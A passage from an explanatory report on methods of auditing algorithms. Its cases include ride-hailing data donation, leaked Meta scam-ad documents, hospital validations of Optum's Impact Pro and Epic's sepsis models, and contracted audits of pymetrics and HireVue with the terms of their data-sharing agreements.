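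A foundation linked to Worker Info Exchange, the study's partner, has since sued Uber. MLex's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over AI pay algorithm for drivers* (2026) reports that the foundation brought a collective claim under Dutch law in September, alleging that Uber sets pay and allocates work through unlawful automated decisions. Uber categorically rejects the allegations. The claim covers about 241,000 drivers, according to the Irish Examiner's *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm*.

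### Data donation

In data donation, users give auditors a copy of what a service showed them or recorded about them. One method is a browser panel, in which participants install software that captures pages as they browse. For its Citizen Browser project, the US news outlet The Markup paid Facebook users to install a custom browser that recorded what appeared in their feeds. Unlike sock puppets, panel members have real friends, interests and histories, and the auditor can ask about their age or politics and compare groups. But a browser panel misses what people see in a phone app, and auditors cannot tell from the captured pages why the platform chose those posts. Operators may also object to such tools, as Facebook did to New York University's Ad Observatory.

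Donation can also supply account records. In *FairFare*, Calacci, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues (2025) built a tool for US ride-hailing drivers to share their trip histories with researchers and labour organisers. Forty-five drivers contributed records of 76,625 rides from 2017 to 2024. Customers paid $24.71 on average, of which drivers received $13.60 in base pay, or 55%, plus $2.82 in tips. Part of the remaining 45% may cover fees, so the company's cut may be smaller. The averages also mix several pricing systems, since Uber does not publish when or where it changes them.

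Every donated sample depends on who volunteers. Suppose 30% of a platform's drivers are unhappy with their pay, and unhappy drivers are twice as likely as the others to donate their data. They will make up about 46% of the sample, however many people take part. An auditor can adjust for age or location if reliable figures exist for the whole workforce, but such figures rarely exist for discontent.

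### Leaked documents: scam ads on Meta's platforms

Leaks can reveal what an operator knew and intended. In 2025 Reuters reported on internal documents that several Meta departments had written over four years. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces the stories, which won a prize for beat reporting.

In a document from late 2024, Meta staff projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion. Another document included an estimate that Meta's platforms showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day. Meta banned an advertiser only if its software calculated at least a 95% probability of fraud, and charged suspected advertisers below that threshold higher prices. An outside auditor could have found examples of such ads, but could not have learned how much revenue they produced or the threshold for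 a ban.

Meta said the documents gave "a selective view" and that the revenue estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads. It said the true figure was lower but declined to give Reuters a new one. In a statement quoted in Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem*, Meta put fraud at less than 10% of revenue. It also said user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months.

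Leaks are weakened by selection, because the leaker chooses which documents to pass on and the journalist chooses what to quote. A document may also be a draft or a proposal that the company never followed. According to one memo, for example, the team vetting suspicious advertisers could not take action costing more than 0.15% of revenue, but Meta said the number came from a projection and was not a firm limit. The revenue estimate is stronger evidence, because Meta confirmed that its staff had made it and disputed only its accuracy.

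Other documents concerned the Ad Library, a public, searchable database of ads on Facebook and Instagram. In 2024, Japanese regulators were using it to check for scams, and Meta feared that Japan would require it to verify every advertiser's identity. Meta staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan used to find scam ads. They repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the suspicious ads that came up. According to the documents, the aim was to make such content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Eventually, staff found no scam ads in these searches for four days in a row. A Japanese legislator publicly praised the decline, and Japan did not impose the rule. Meta then extended the method to other markets, including the United States, Europe and India.

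Meta told Reuters that this was not misleading, because it had removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the library. It said that fewer scam ads in the library meant fewer on the platforms.

That is true of the deleted ads, but the searches still don't reliably measure the rest. Suppose a platform carries 10,000 scam ads, of which 1,000 match the words that regulators usually search for. If staff delete 990 of those, a regulator will find 99% fewer scam ads, although the total has fallen by only 9.9%. A regulator that treated its accurate counts as a measure of all scam ads would greatly overestimate the fall. The same problem can affect any audit that relies on a fixed set of queries which the operator can observe or guess. Auditors can reduce it by changing their search terms or, where the operator's tools allow it, by sampling ads at random.

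Auditors can also look for evidence outside Meta's ad library. Police in Singapore reported in February 2024 that scammers had reached more than 90% of the country's social-media fraud victims through Facebook or Instagram. Horwitz tested Meta's controls by buying ads through agencies that worked with Meta's Chinese partners. The ads promised a return of 10% a week, ran for a week in November 2025 and reached more than 20,000 users.

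## Audits of medical algorithms using hospital records

A hospital that runs a vendor's model keeps the model's scores alongside its patients' diagnoses, test results and bills, so it already has the kind of outcome data that ProPublica had to assemble from a county clerk's website. If privacy rules and its contract with the vendor allow, the hospital can open these records to researchers without the vendor's help. Such audits have found serious faults in two products that hospitals use across the United States, one that selects patients for extra care and one that warns of sepsis.

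### A score that predicted cost

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs a dedicated nurse and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use software to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer and colleagues did not name the product they examined, but Government Technology identified it as Impact Pro, which belongs to UnitedHealth Group. The hospital in the study automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile, and prompted doctors to consider the programme for patients who scored above the 55th.

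The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients, using scores from 2013 to 2015 and the race patients had reported to the hospital. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and other measurements also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

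To estimate the effect on selection, the researchers simulated a programme without this gap. They compared White patients just above the 97th percentile with Black patients just below it, and swapped them whenever the Black patient was sicker, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. Black patients' share of automatic selections rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The 46.5% figure measures the size of the gap, not what a better algorithm would achieve, because the simulation used illnesses that no algorithm could have known in advance.

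The problem was the label, the following year's medical cost. The algorithm predicted it about equally well for both groups. Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995 at the median score, and $35,541 and $34,059 in the top 5% of scores. But among people with the same number of chronic illnesses, the health system spent $1,801 less a year per Black patient, so an accurate forecast of cost ranked Black patients below equally sick White patients.

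The records could not fully explain the lower spending on Black patients. These patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients face obstacles such as transport and childcare even when insured, and that some Black patients trust the health system less. They cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up more preventive care than those assigned to other doctors.

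### What less access would have shown

A paired test would have found nothing, because race was not an input and two invented patients who differed only in race would have received the same score. Black patients were sicker, with 1.9 active illnesses on average compared with 1.2 for White patients. An auditor who didn't know this could have mistaken their slightly higher average score for favourable treatment, along with their larger share of automatic selections (17.7%, compared with 11.9% of the sample).

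| What the auditor holds | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to submit invented patients | Change only the patient's race | Score does not change |
| Scores and race | Compare average scores | Black patients at the 52nd percentile, White patients at the 50th |
| Scores, race and later costs | Compare costs at the same score | Roughly equal |
| Scores, race and later health | Compare illness at the same score | Black patients have 26% more chronic conditions at the 97th percentile |

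An outsider who could query the product and suspected that it relied on cost might have learned more by submitting two invented patients with the same diagnoses but different past spending. The two would probably have received different scores. Researchers had known for two decades that the health system spent less on Black patients than on others with the same needs, so the outsider could have suspected that the product harmed Black patients, but the test would not have measured that harm.

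The use of cost as a label was also known. The Society of Actuaries had judged the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted cost. It couldn't have found the problem by testing them against cost, because using cost as the label had caused it.

### Changing the label

Because they had the inputs and several kinds of outcome, the researchers could also test a remedy. They trained three new models on two-thirds of the data, changing only the label, and tested them on the rest. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk 3% for the model that predicted total cost, 21.0% for the one that predicted avoidable costs (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and 26.7% for the one that predicted active chronic conditions.

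The change made the algorithm worse at finding expensive patients. The group chosen by predicted illness accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the group chosen by predicted cost. But it accounted for more of the chronic conditions, 14.8% compared with 10.5%.

Doctors made the final decisions on enrolment, but they did little to correct the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random from those with the same scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant in the paper's own test. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%.

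### Consent, and the manufacturer's response

The hospital supplied the records, and the researchers worked independently of the manufacturer and took no money from it. Three of the four held posts at teaching hospitals in Boston. Only the health system's ethics board oversaw the work. The researchers could not publish the records because of patient privacy, so they released their code with an artificial dataset, which let other researchers check the method but not the result.

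The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients across the country and found the same bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. The manufacturer joined too late to influence the original result, but it contributed national data that no single hospital had.

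Optum, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that developed the algorithm, was less accommodating in public. It thanked the researchers but called their conclusion "misleading", according to a news report preserved in the AI Incident Database. It also stressed that the cost forecast was only one part of the product. On 25 October 2019, the day the study appeared, two New York State regulators wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive. They told the company to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or to stop using it.

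It is unclear whether hospitals received the corrected version. Obermeyer and colleagues described its release as a goal for a future round of development, and Optum did not say at the time whether it would adopt the change. The 84% reduction was measured in a test and does not show what happened to patients afterwards.

The study gave other companies a definition of bias to test their models against. In 2020, the consulting firm Milliman applied it to two of its risk models for older patients and reported no sign of bias, though it was auditing its own product.

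### The first Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and about one in three patients who die in US hospitals has it. Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague. In 2018 Epic released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis about every 15 minutes and can alert staff when the score is high. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83.

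Researchers at the University of Michigan's health system, which used the model, tested it on the hospital's own records. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined 38,455 hospital stays, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63. At the hospital's cut-off score of 6, it raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%). Only 12% of those patients had sepsis, and the model missed 1,709 sepsis cases (67%).

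Much of the gap between the two sets of figures comes from different definitions of sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh did not consider Epic's analysis wrong, but thought its definition had little clinical meaning. As with Impact Pro, the label recorded what the health system did rather than how ill the patient was.

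Epic objected that the hospital had chosen a low cut-off, which produces more false alarms, and that the study left out the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. The low cut-off doesn't explain the low AUC, because AUC doesn't depend on the cut-off, and a higher cut-off would have missed even more cases. Tuning could not have helped much either if it meant only moving the cut-off. Wong and colleagues describe retraining on a hospital's own data as a feature Epic added in the second version.

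In a statement quoted in TechTarget's *Data Questions Sepsis Prediction Models, Predictive Analytics*, Epic also argued that the model would probably have caught 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. These patients had sepsis and an alert but did not get antibiotics in time. The number is correct, but it amounts to one patient for every 38 stays with an alert.

Epic denied that its model was secret, saying that hospital administrators could see the full formula and all the inputs, according to Fierce Healthcare. If so, Epic's customers had something close to white-box access. But they could not have learned from the formula alone how often the model was wrong at their hospital.

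### Predictions made before treatment

A second Michigan team examined whether the model flagged sepsis before doctors suspected it. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders a blood culture, and the score jumps at 12:15 because the order is now in the record. If the patient doesn't meet the formal criteria for sepsis until later, the alert will look like a successful prediction even though it gave the doctor no new information.

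The researchers used the hospital's records of about 77,000 patients, which contained the time of every score and order, so they could discard the late predictions. According to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, the AUC was 0.87 when they counted predictions from the whole stay. It was 0.62 for predictions made before the patient met the criteria and 0.53, little better than chance, for those made before a blood culture. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites an AUC of 0.47 from the same research for predictions made before treatment began.

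Without help from Epic, the Michigan researchers inferred from the timing of the predictions that some of the model's inputs probably reflected the doctors' own suspicions.

### The evidence from several hospitals

A meta-analysis by Patel and colleagues suggests that the Michigan results were not peculiar to one hospital. It covers 22 studies of seven Epic models. Three of those studies, with 922,754 patients, concern the sepsis model, and their pooled AUC is 0.65. The evidence is narrower than the number of patients implies, because two of the three are the Michigan studies, which used records from the same hospital in overlapping years.

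The third study covered nine other hospitals, where the AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. A pooled average therefore gives little information about how the model will perform at a particular hospital.

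Epic's figures were sometimes closer to the independent ones. Patel and colleagues found a pooled AUC of 0.79 for Epic's general deterioration model, which predicts intensive-care transfers and deaths, compared with 0.80 in Epic's own data. For the hospital readmission model, the figures were 0.70 and Epic's 0.73. The gap was larger for the end-of-life model, at 0.76 and Epic's 0.89.

Epic replied that most of the studies concerned its first-generation models. In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, a spokesperson said that hospitals could adapt the current sepsis model to their own patients, and pointed to an independent validation at four health systems. That validation largely supports Epic. Wong and colleagues ran the original and current models on the same patients, and the current one did better at every site. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92,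 compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. But more than 100 organisations were still using the original in August 2025, so the older results still matter to patients.

### The newer model

Two other groups have tested the newer version, each at a single health system. Dutta and colleagues trained it on records from Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts, then ran it there from March to August 2024. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues tested the standard version, without local training, at the three hospitals of Tufts Medicine (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, 2026).

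| | Wong and colleagues | Dutta and colleagues | Tuttle and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital visits | 227,091 | 198,494 | 31,951 |
| Health systems | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Trained on local records | Yes | Yes | No |
| AUC per visit | 0.82–0.92 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| AUC per prediction | 0.75–0.85 (next 12 hours) | 0.84 (next 8 hours) | 0.62 (next 8 hours) |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis, at a cut-off that caught about 60% of cases | 13–26% | 20% | 14.5% |

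The two AUC rows differ because the model scores each patient many times. In the per-visit analysis, Tuttle and colleagues used the highest score from the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients without sepsis, the highest score of the whole stay. This measures whether the model ever gave the right patients a high score. But a doctor has to respond to each alert as it arrives, without knowing what will happen later, so in the per-prediction analysis the researchers checked, hour by hour, whether sepsis followed within the next eight hours. They found 24 false alerts for every true one, compared with six in the per-visit analysis.

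Hospitals often mute repeat alerts so that staff don't ignore them. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours after each alert, the AUC fell to 0.53. They attribute the drop to early false alarms, which can silence later alerts that would have been useful. Their results are not directly comparable with those of the other two studies, because Tufts had not trained the model on its own patients and because Tuttle and colleagues averaged the AUC across the hours since admission.

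Dutta and colleagues had a cleaner design in one respect, because their hospitals ran the model silently, so doctors never saw the scores and could not react to them. At the four systems that Wong and colleagues studied, the model was already sending alerts. An alert might lead a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which would help to classify the patient as a sepsis case and make the model look more accurate. Wong and colleagues consider a large effect unlikely, because the overall rate of sepsis did not change after the new model was introduced.

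At the cut-off that best balanced missed cases against false alarms, the model at Mass General Brigham flagged 21% of visits and caught 82% of sepsis cases, with a median warning of 3.4 hours. About 11% of the flagged patients had sepsis. The overall AUC of 0.89 is inflated because 68% of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, who are relatively easy to tell apart from patients with sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75.

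The newer model seems to depend less on doctors' suspicions. Using the definition of sepsis on which the model was trained, Dutta and colleagues found no drop in AUC when they kept only predictions made before a blood culture or antibiotics. The AUC did fall to 0.75 when they kept only predictions made before the first lactate test, which doctors also order when they suspect sepsis. Wong and colleagues kept only predictions made before the earliest of these three events and found AUCs of 0.80 to 0.90.

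None of these validations shows whether the alerts help patients. The best evidence for Epic's model is a study that compared sepsis deaths before and after a hospital introduced alerts based on the first version. The odds of dying from sepsis were 44% lower afterward. Dutta and colleagues doubt the result, because the study relied on billing codes and because staff who are looking harder for sepsis may record milder cases that patients would have survived anyway.

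*Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) examines a vendor's sepsis model for children at two emergency departments. The model was less accurate than the vendor had reported, but after the hospitals introduced it, children with sepsis received fluids about 17 minutes sooner. Deaths within 30 days fell from 6% to 4%, a change that could be due to chance.

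### What hospital records leave out

The definition of the outcome can change an audit's result even when the records are the same. Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions of sepsis to the same patients and predictions. The definition common in research gave 5,832 cases and an AUC of 0.89, one based on the rules for US hospital quality reporting gave 2,366 cases and 0.94, and the public-health surveillance definition gave 3,881 cases and 0.85. A vendor and an auditor could in good faith choose different definitions and publish different figures, so an audit that reports all three is harder to dispute.

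An audit's results also depend on which patients it excludes. Epic advises hospitals not to rely on scores from a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up between 10% and 30% of cases, depending on the site. The model gave no usable warning for them, and if the study had counted them as missed, the cut-off that caught 60% of cases at Michigan would have caught only about 42%.

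Results from one place and period may not hold elsewhere. When the Covid-19 pandemic began, the first Epic model's alerts rose sharply at 24 hospitals even though the hospitals had fewer patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. The Impact Pro finding is more likely than most to hold elsewhere, because the manufacturer reproduced it on national data.

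Hospital records also omit people who never reached care. Everyone in the study by Obermeyer and colleagues had insurance and a primary-care doctor. Even for these patients, the records include a chronic condition only if someone has diagnosed it. If doctors missed more illness in Black patients than in White ones, the true gap was wider than the study found.

The sepsis studies have a similar gap. Wong and colleagues counted a case only if the patient received both cultures and antibiotics, so their data leave out cases that doctors never treated. Suppose 100 patients have sepsis and doctors treat 80 of them. If the model flags 48 of those 80 but only two of the other 20, an auditor will report that it caught 60% of cases, when it caught 50%. The audit could also understate the share of cases the model caught, and the auditor cannot tell from these records which error occurred. Having doctors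 review a random sample of patient files would catch some of the missing cases, but it takes far more staff time than a database query.

Many hospitals do not have that staff. Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly introduce sepsis tools without testing them first. An editorial published with the 2021 Michigan study urged health systems to employ data scientists who could do this testing, and warned that hospitals might be unable to check more complex models on their own. Epic also recommends using at least 35,000 hospital or emergency visits to train its newer sepsis model locally. Most of the published tests come from large academic health systems, which have the researchers and the data. Smaller hospitals with less severely ill patients may get better results from the model than those centres did, but few are able to test this.

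## Audits under contract and the terms of data-sharing agreements

A company that agrees to an audit can give auditors access to its source code, training data and staff, which they rarely get from outside tests or leaks. In return, it usually wants a contract that sets which questions the auditors may ask and what they may publish. Two 2020 audits of US hiring software had very different terms.

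### The pymetrics audit

pymetrics sold employers a screening tool built on 12 short computer games. At least 50 of an employer's current staff played the games, and pymetrics trained a model to pick out applicants who played like them. The company promised that every model would meet the four-fifths rule, a US guideline under which a group's pass rate should be at least 80% of the rate for the group that passes most often. If 50% of men and 42% of women pass, the ratio is 0.84 and the model meets the rule.

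Christo Wilson and three colleagues at Northeastern University in Boston checked that promise. Their contract fixed the subject of the audit. Within it they chose five questions, which they did not disclose to the company in advance. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, reported these answers in 2021:

- The code calculated the four-fifths rule correctly for both sexes and five racial and ethnic categories.
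- The models did not use race or sex as inputs.
- The auditors fed the system skewed and invented data, as a dishonest client might, but could not get a biased model past its checks.
- The software would not have stopped a careless employee from releasing an untested model. Instead, pymetrics relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist.
- Some groups had more missing game data than others, but the way pymetrics filled the gaps did not noticeably change the test results.

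The auditors concluded that pymetrics had passed. They had agreed beforehand not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule or examine combined groups such as Black women. They also did not examine the company's yearly checks on models already in use, or whether the games predict performance at work, a question they did not feel qualified to judge as computer scientists. *Who audits the auditors* objects that the audit therefore didn't address whether the tool finds the best applicants. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* considers the audit thorough but notes that it gave no bias figures for finished models.

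pymetrics paid $104,465 for the work, as a grant to the university rather than a fee to the auditors. The auditors say they received all of it before they delivered their findings. They kept their tests secret from the company and had the final say over the text. They also published the contract and budget, along with a promise by Wilson not to work for a competitor of pymetrics (Wilson, in *Algorithm Audits*). Four pymetrics employees are co-authors of the 2021 paper, which states that they did not materially write or alter the audit's methods or results. The auditors alone wrote a separate report, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process* by Wilson, Mislove and colleagues.

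### What real applications showed

A second group, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, later obtained pymetrics's records of 4.2 million real applications for 1,746 positions, from December 2018 to December 2022. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) reports that the tool recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants overall, a ratio of 0.90, which is well above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. The group then tested each position separately. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 10.6% had a statistically significant ratio below 0.8. Those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black people.

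Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, explained in *Q&A* (Smith, 2026) how an average can hide such gaps. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white people apply for each of two jobs, one in a warehouse and one in finance. The tool recommends 80 Black and 50 white applicants for the warehouse job, and 30 Black and 60 white applicants for the finance job. Overall it recommends 55% of each group, yet it recommends Black applicants for the finance job at half the rate of white applicants. Official guidance for New York City's hiring-audit law includes an example that appears to merge data in this way.

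The later results don't show that the first auditors made a mistake. They examined whether pymetrics tested its models before release on a reference group of past players, with equal numbers from each race and sex. Applicants for a particular job may play differently from that group. Wilson and colleagues had warned of this and pointed to the yearly checks as a safeguard, but those checks were outside their audit. The 2026 figures suggest that the checks either missed many of the gaps or came too late for many applicants.

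### The HireVue audit

HireVue sells video interviews and tests that employers use to rank candidates. It hired ORCAA, a consultancy led by Cathy O'Neil. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers one use of one product, a ready-made assessment for early-career candidates. ORCAA read HireVue's documents and interviewed its staff, a client, a fairness researcher and groups that represent minority and neuro-atypical candidates. It then agreed with HireVue on a list of fixes.

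ORCAA did not examine HireVue's code or training data, according to The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021). HireVue's chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, said the company had not limited ORCAA's access. ORCAA concluded that the assessments worked "as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". Brookings points out, however, that ORCAA did not analyse HireVue's data independently. ORCAA also accepted the company's word that fixes were under way.

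The interviews and the analysis they prompted had some value. HireVue's software set aside about 5% of videos for a person to score, often because the answers were very short, and the rate differed between ethnic groups. HireVue closed the gap by letting the algorithm score short answers. A review of the code alone might not have raised this issue, or the concern that some groups were more likely to abandon the assessment.

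In a press release, HireVue (2021) called the audited assessment "a representative use case". ORCAA's report describes it as "not necessarily common or representative" of the business, because ORCAA had asked for a difficult case. HireVue told critics that its release had specified the scenario and that the report was public. But in January 2021, readers had to sign a legal agreement to see the eight-page report, according to VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed*. ORCAA's website referred readers to HireVue for the report (Appel, 2021, *ORCAA's audit of HireVue is live*), and O'Neil told The Markup that she could not comment on the audit. By April 2022, anyone could download the report from HireVue's website, according to HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really* (2022).

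### What the clauses protect and what they could suppress

The table lists the main terms of the contract between Northeastern University and pymetrics. For each type of clause, the last column gives a finding that the clause could suppress, whether or not an operator intends it to.

| Clause | pymetrics contract | Protects | Could suppress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope of questions | Whether models meet the four-fifths rule | The company, from an open-ended search | Faults outside the agreed question |
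| Data fields | Game results, sex and race, without names | Players' privacy | Discrimination by age, disability or anything else not in the file |
| Who runs the queries | The auditors, on a virtual machine that pymetrics supplied | Code and data, from copying | Unwelcome results, if the company runs the queries itself |
| Confidentiality | Code, data and internal manuals, for three years | Trade secrets | Evidence that readers need to check a finding |
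| Pre-publication review | 30 days, with no right to edit | Patents and trade secrets | Urgent findings, through delay |
| Redaction | Auditors remove what pymetrics identifies as proprietary | Trade secrets | The cause of a fault |
| Payment | Three instalments | The auditors' ability to do the work | Criticism, if auditors fear losing money |
| Security | Encryption, access logs, and deletion within 24 hours of the project's end | Players' privacy | Errors that somebody notices later |
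| Withdrawal | Either side may leave with 90 days' notice | Both sides, from an unwanted commitment | Whatever the auditors had not yet finished |

The scope clause also restricted the auditors to using the data only to validate pymetrics's method, and they needed a new agreement even to continue the same project. If they had noticed signs of some other problem, they could not have used the data to investigate it.

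A right to preview a report is much weaker than a right to change it. pymetrics could use the 30 days to fix a fault and have the auditors report the fix, but it could not make them remove the finding. Computer-security researchers give software companies similar notice of flaws. Some auditors refuse even a preview. Rumman Chowdhury, who founded the auditing company Parity, told The Markup that she had turned down clients who demanded to review an audit before its release.

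Redaction did limit what the public could read. At pymetrics's request, the auditors removed the section of their report on how the company trains its models, but the joint paper includes a less detailed account. If the audit had found a fault in that process, readers might have learned of the fault but not its cause. Obermeyer and colleagues had no confidentiality agreement with the health algorithm's manufacturer, so they could explain that the fault came from predicting cost.

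The requirement to delete the data protected players but made the results harder to defend. The contract gave the auditors up to 60 days after the project ended to deliver the final report, but by then they should already have deleted the data. If pymetrics had disputed a figure in the report, the auditors could not have rerun the analysis.

The contract also allowed pymetrics to pay the last third of the fee up to 30 days after the project ended, without saying whether payment had to come before the meeting about the main findings. Pymetrics could therefore have heard the findings before paying in full, though the auditors avoided this problem in practice. An auditor's interest in future income is harder to address by contract, and Brookings observes that the more thorough of the two hiring audits came from academics who did not depend on audit fees. O'Neil told The Markup that she most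 often loses work because lawyers fear finding a problem that the company cannot fix.

When the operator runs a query, the auditor has to rely on the operator's account of what happened. Bommasani and colleagues asked pymetrics to score 1,000 randomly chosen applicants on 495 models, to see whether anyone would fail them all. Nobody did, but the results covered only 939 people because pymetrics had changed its computer systems over the years. The researchers also warn that their findings may discourage other vendors from sharing data. Even without a withdrawal clause, an operator can refuse the next audit. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, likewise depends on its agreements with AI companies.

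### Social Science One

The best-known attempt to design fair terms for sharing a company's data began in April 2018, soon after the scandal over Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data. Gary King, a political scientist at Harvard, and Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, founded Social Science One to give academics Facebook data on elections and democracy. A small commission of academics would sign confidentiality agreements and help choose the data. Other researchers would apply to use it and could publish without Facebook's approval. Charitable foundations would pay for the research so that Facebook would not be funding studies of itself.

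The first dataset was to cover web links that people shared on Facebook. King and Persily expected the work to take about two months, but it took 20. Facebook's concerns about privacy law and the risk of users being identified delayed the release, and in 2019 the foundations threatened to end their funding. Researchers received the full dataset in February 2020. It covered about 38 million links and showed how many people had viewed, clicked or shared each one, by country, age and sex. For US users, it also included an estimate of political leaning.

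Facebook had added random noise to these counts using a method called differential privacy, which makes the published figures almost the same whether or not any one person is in the data. The noise matters little for large counts but can overwhelm small ones. If it has a standard deviation of 40, a link with 10,000 clicks will usually appear within 80 of the true number, an error of less than 1%, but one with 30 clicks could easily appear to have 90, or minus 20.

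Noise can also make a relationship look weaker than it is. If researchers use noisy click counts to predict something else, the slope they estimate is, on average, the true slope multiplied by V ÷ (V + σ²), where V is the variance of the true counts and σ² is the variance of the noise. When the two variances are equal, the estimated slope is on average half the true one. Facebook disclosed how much noise it had added, so researchers could correct for this, but they could not recover the detail for rarely shared links.

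They could not correct for an error that nobody had told them about. In 2021 Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino compared the dataset with a public Facebook report on widely viewed content and found the figures did not match. That September, the New York Times and the Washington Post reported that Facebook had left out users with no detectable political leaning, roughly half of its US users. Facebook apologised and called the omission a technical error.

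The omission could seriously distort a study of politics. If 20% of users with a clear leaning saw a false story, compared with 4% of an equally large group without one, the true share would be 12%, but the dataset would show 20%. The researchers had independent funding and were free to publish, but these terms gave them no way to detect that half the people were missing.

### Checking supplied data

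Giglietto's method, comparing the data with a total from another source, is the simplest check. But it works only if such a total exists and the operator did not produce both figures from the same faulty records.

Auditors can also draw the sample themselves. The pymetrics contract called for Wilson to work with the company on a database query to verify that the data were a random draw. But pymetrics picked the random sample of five model files that the auditors received, and the auditors list the company's good faith among their assumptions. They did watch an employee build and release a model, which let them confirm that the process matched the code they had studied. Brookings recommends that auditors look for signs of manipulation and generally not assume good faith.

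A third method is to look for records the auditor knows should be there. If a share m of records is missing at random, the chance that n known records are all present is (1 − m)ⁿ. With 10% missing, 29 known records give a 95% chance of finding at least one gap. This check could have failed at Facebook because the users were not missing at random. People who volunteer for a study of politics tend to have clear political leanings, so most of their records would have been present. The check also requires matching records to named people, which contracts for de-identified data usually forbid.

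### Ways to share sensitive records

HIPAA, the US health-privacy rules, lets a hospital share de-identified files without patients' permission. To de-identify a file, the hospital can remove 18 types of identifier, including names, most geographic detail and all dates except the year, or have an expert certify that the risk of identifying anyone is very small. An auditor who receives such a file cannot link patients to outside records, such as a death register. If the dates are removed, the auditor may also be unable to reconstruct the order of events. Without them, the University of Michigan researchers could not have separated sepsis alerts that came before a blood test from those that came after it. A hospital can also share a "limited data set", which keeps dates and towns, if the recipient signs a data-use agreement.

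Secure rooms keep the records on the owner's premises. OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* describes research centres run by the US government, where approved researchers work on a secure computer without their own devices. They submit their code and leave, and staff later review the code, run it and send back the output. Researchers therefore cannot take records away or quickly follow up an odd result. Reviewers also commonly withhold figures for very small groups, which can hide harm to a small minority.

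In remote execution, the auditor's code runs where the data is stored. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, describes how this works with its program PySyft. The owner loads the real records onto a server along with a fake version in the same format. The auditor downloads the fake version, writes and tests code on it, and submits the code. If the owner approves, the code runs on the real records and the auditor receives only the answer. This is more flexible than an interface limited to a set list of questions.

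But the owner sees every question before deciding whether to answer it, so the auditor can't keep tests secret as Wilson and colleagues did. The auditor also can't browse the real records and notice something unexpected. Where several organisations hold parts of the data, OpenMined proposes a secure enclave, a chip that can prove which software it is running. It would assure the auditor that the right code had run, but not that the owner had supplied complete data, so it would not have revealed that half of the US users were missing from the Facebook dataset.

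Remote execution also depends on the owner remaining willing to take part. OpenMined announced a partnership with Twitter's machine-learning ethics team to let outsiders study the company's non-public data this way. Twitter laid off most of that team in November 2022, shortly after Elon Musk bought the company.

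## Systems studied both with and without the operator's help

Researchers or journalists have studied Airbnb, social media feeds and Dutch welfare-fraud scores, or similar systems, with different amounts of help from the operator. Comparing these studies can help show what access contributes. A hospital audit and a test of Facebook's ads differ in too many other ways for that comparison.

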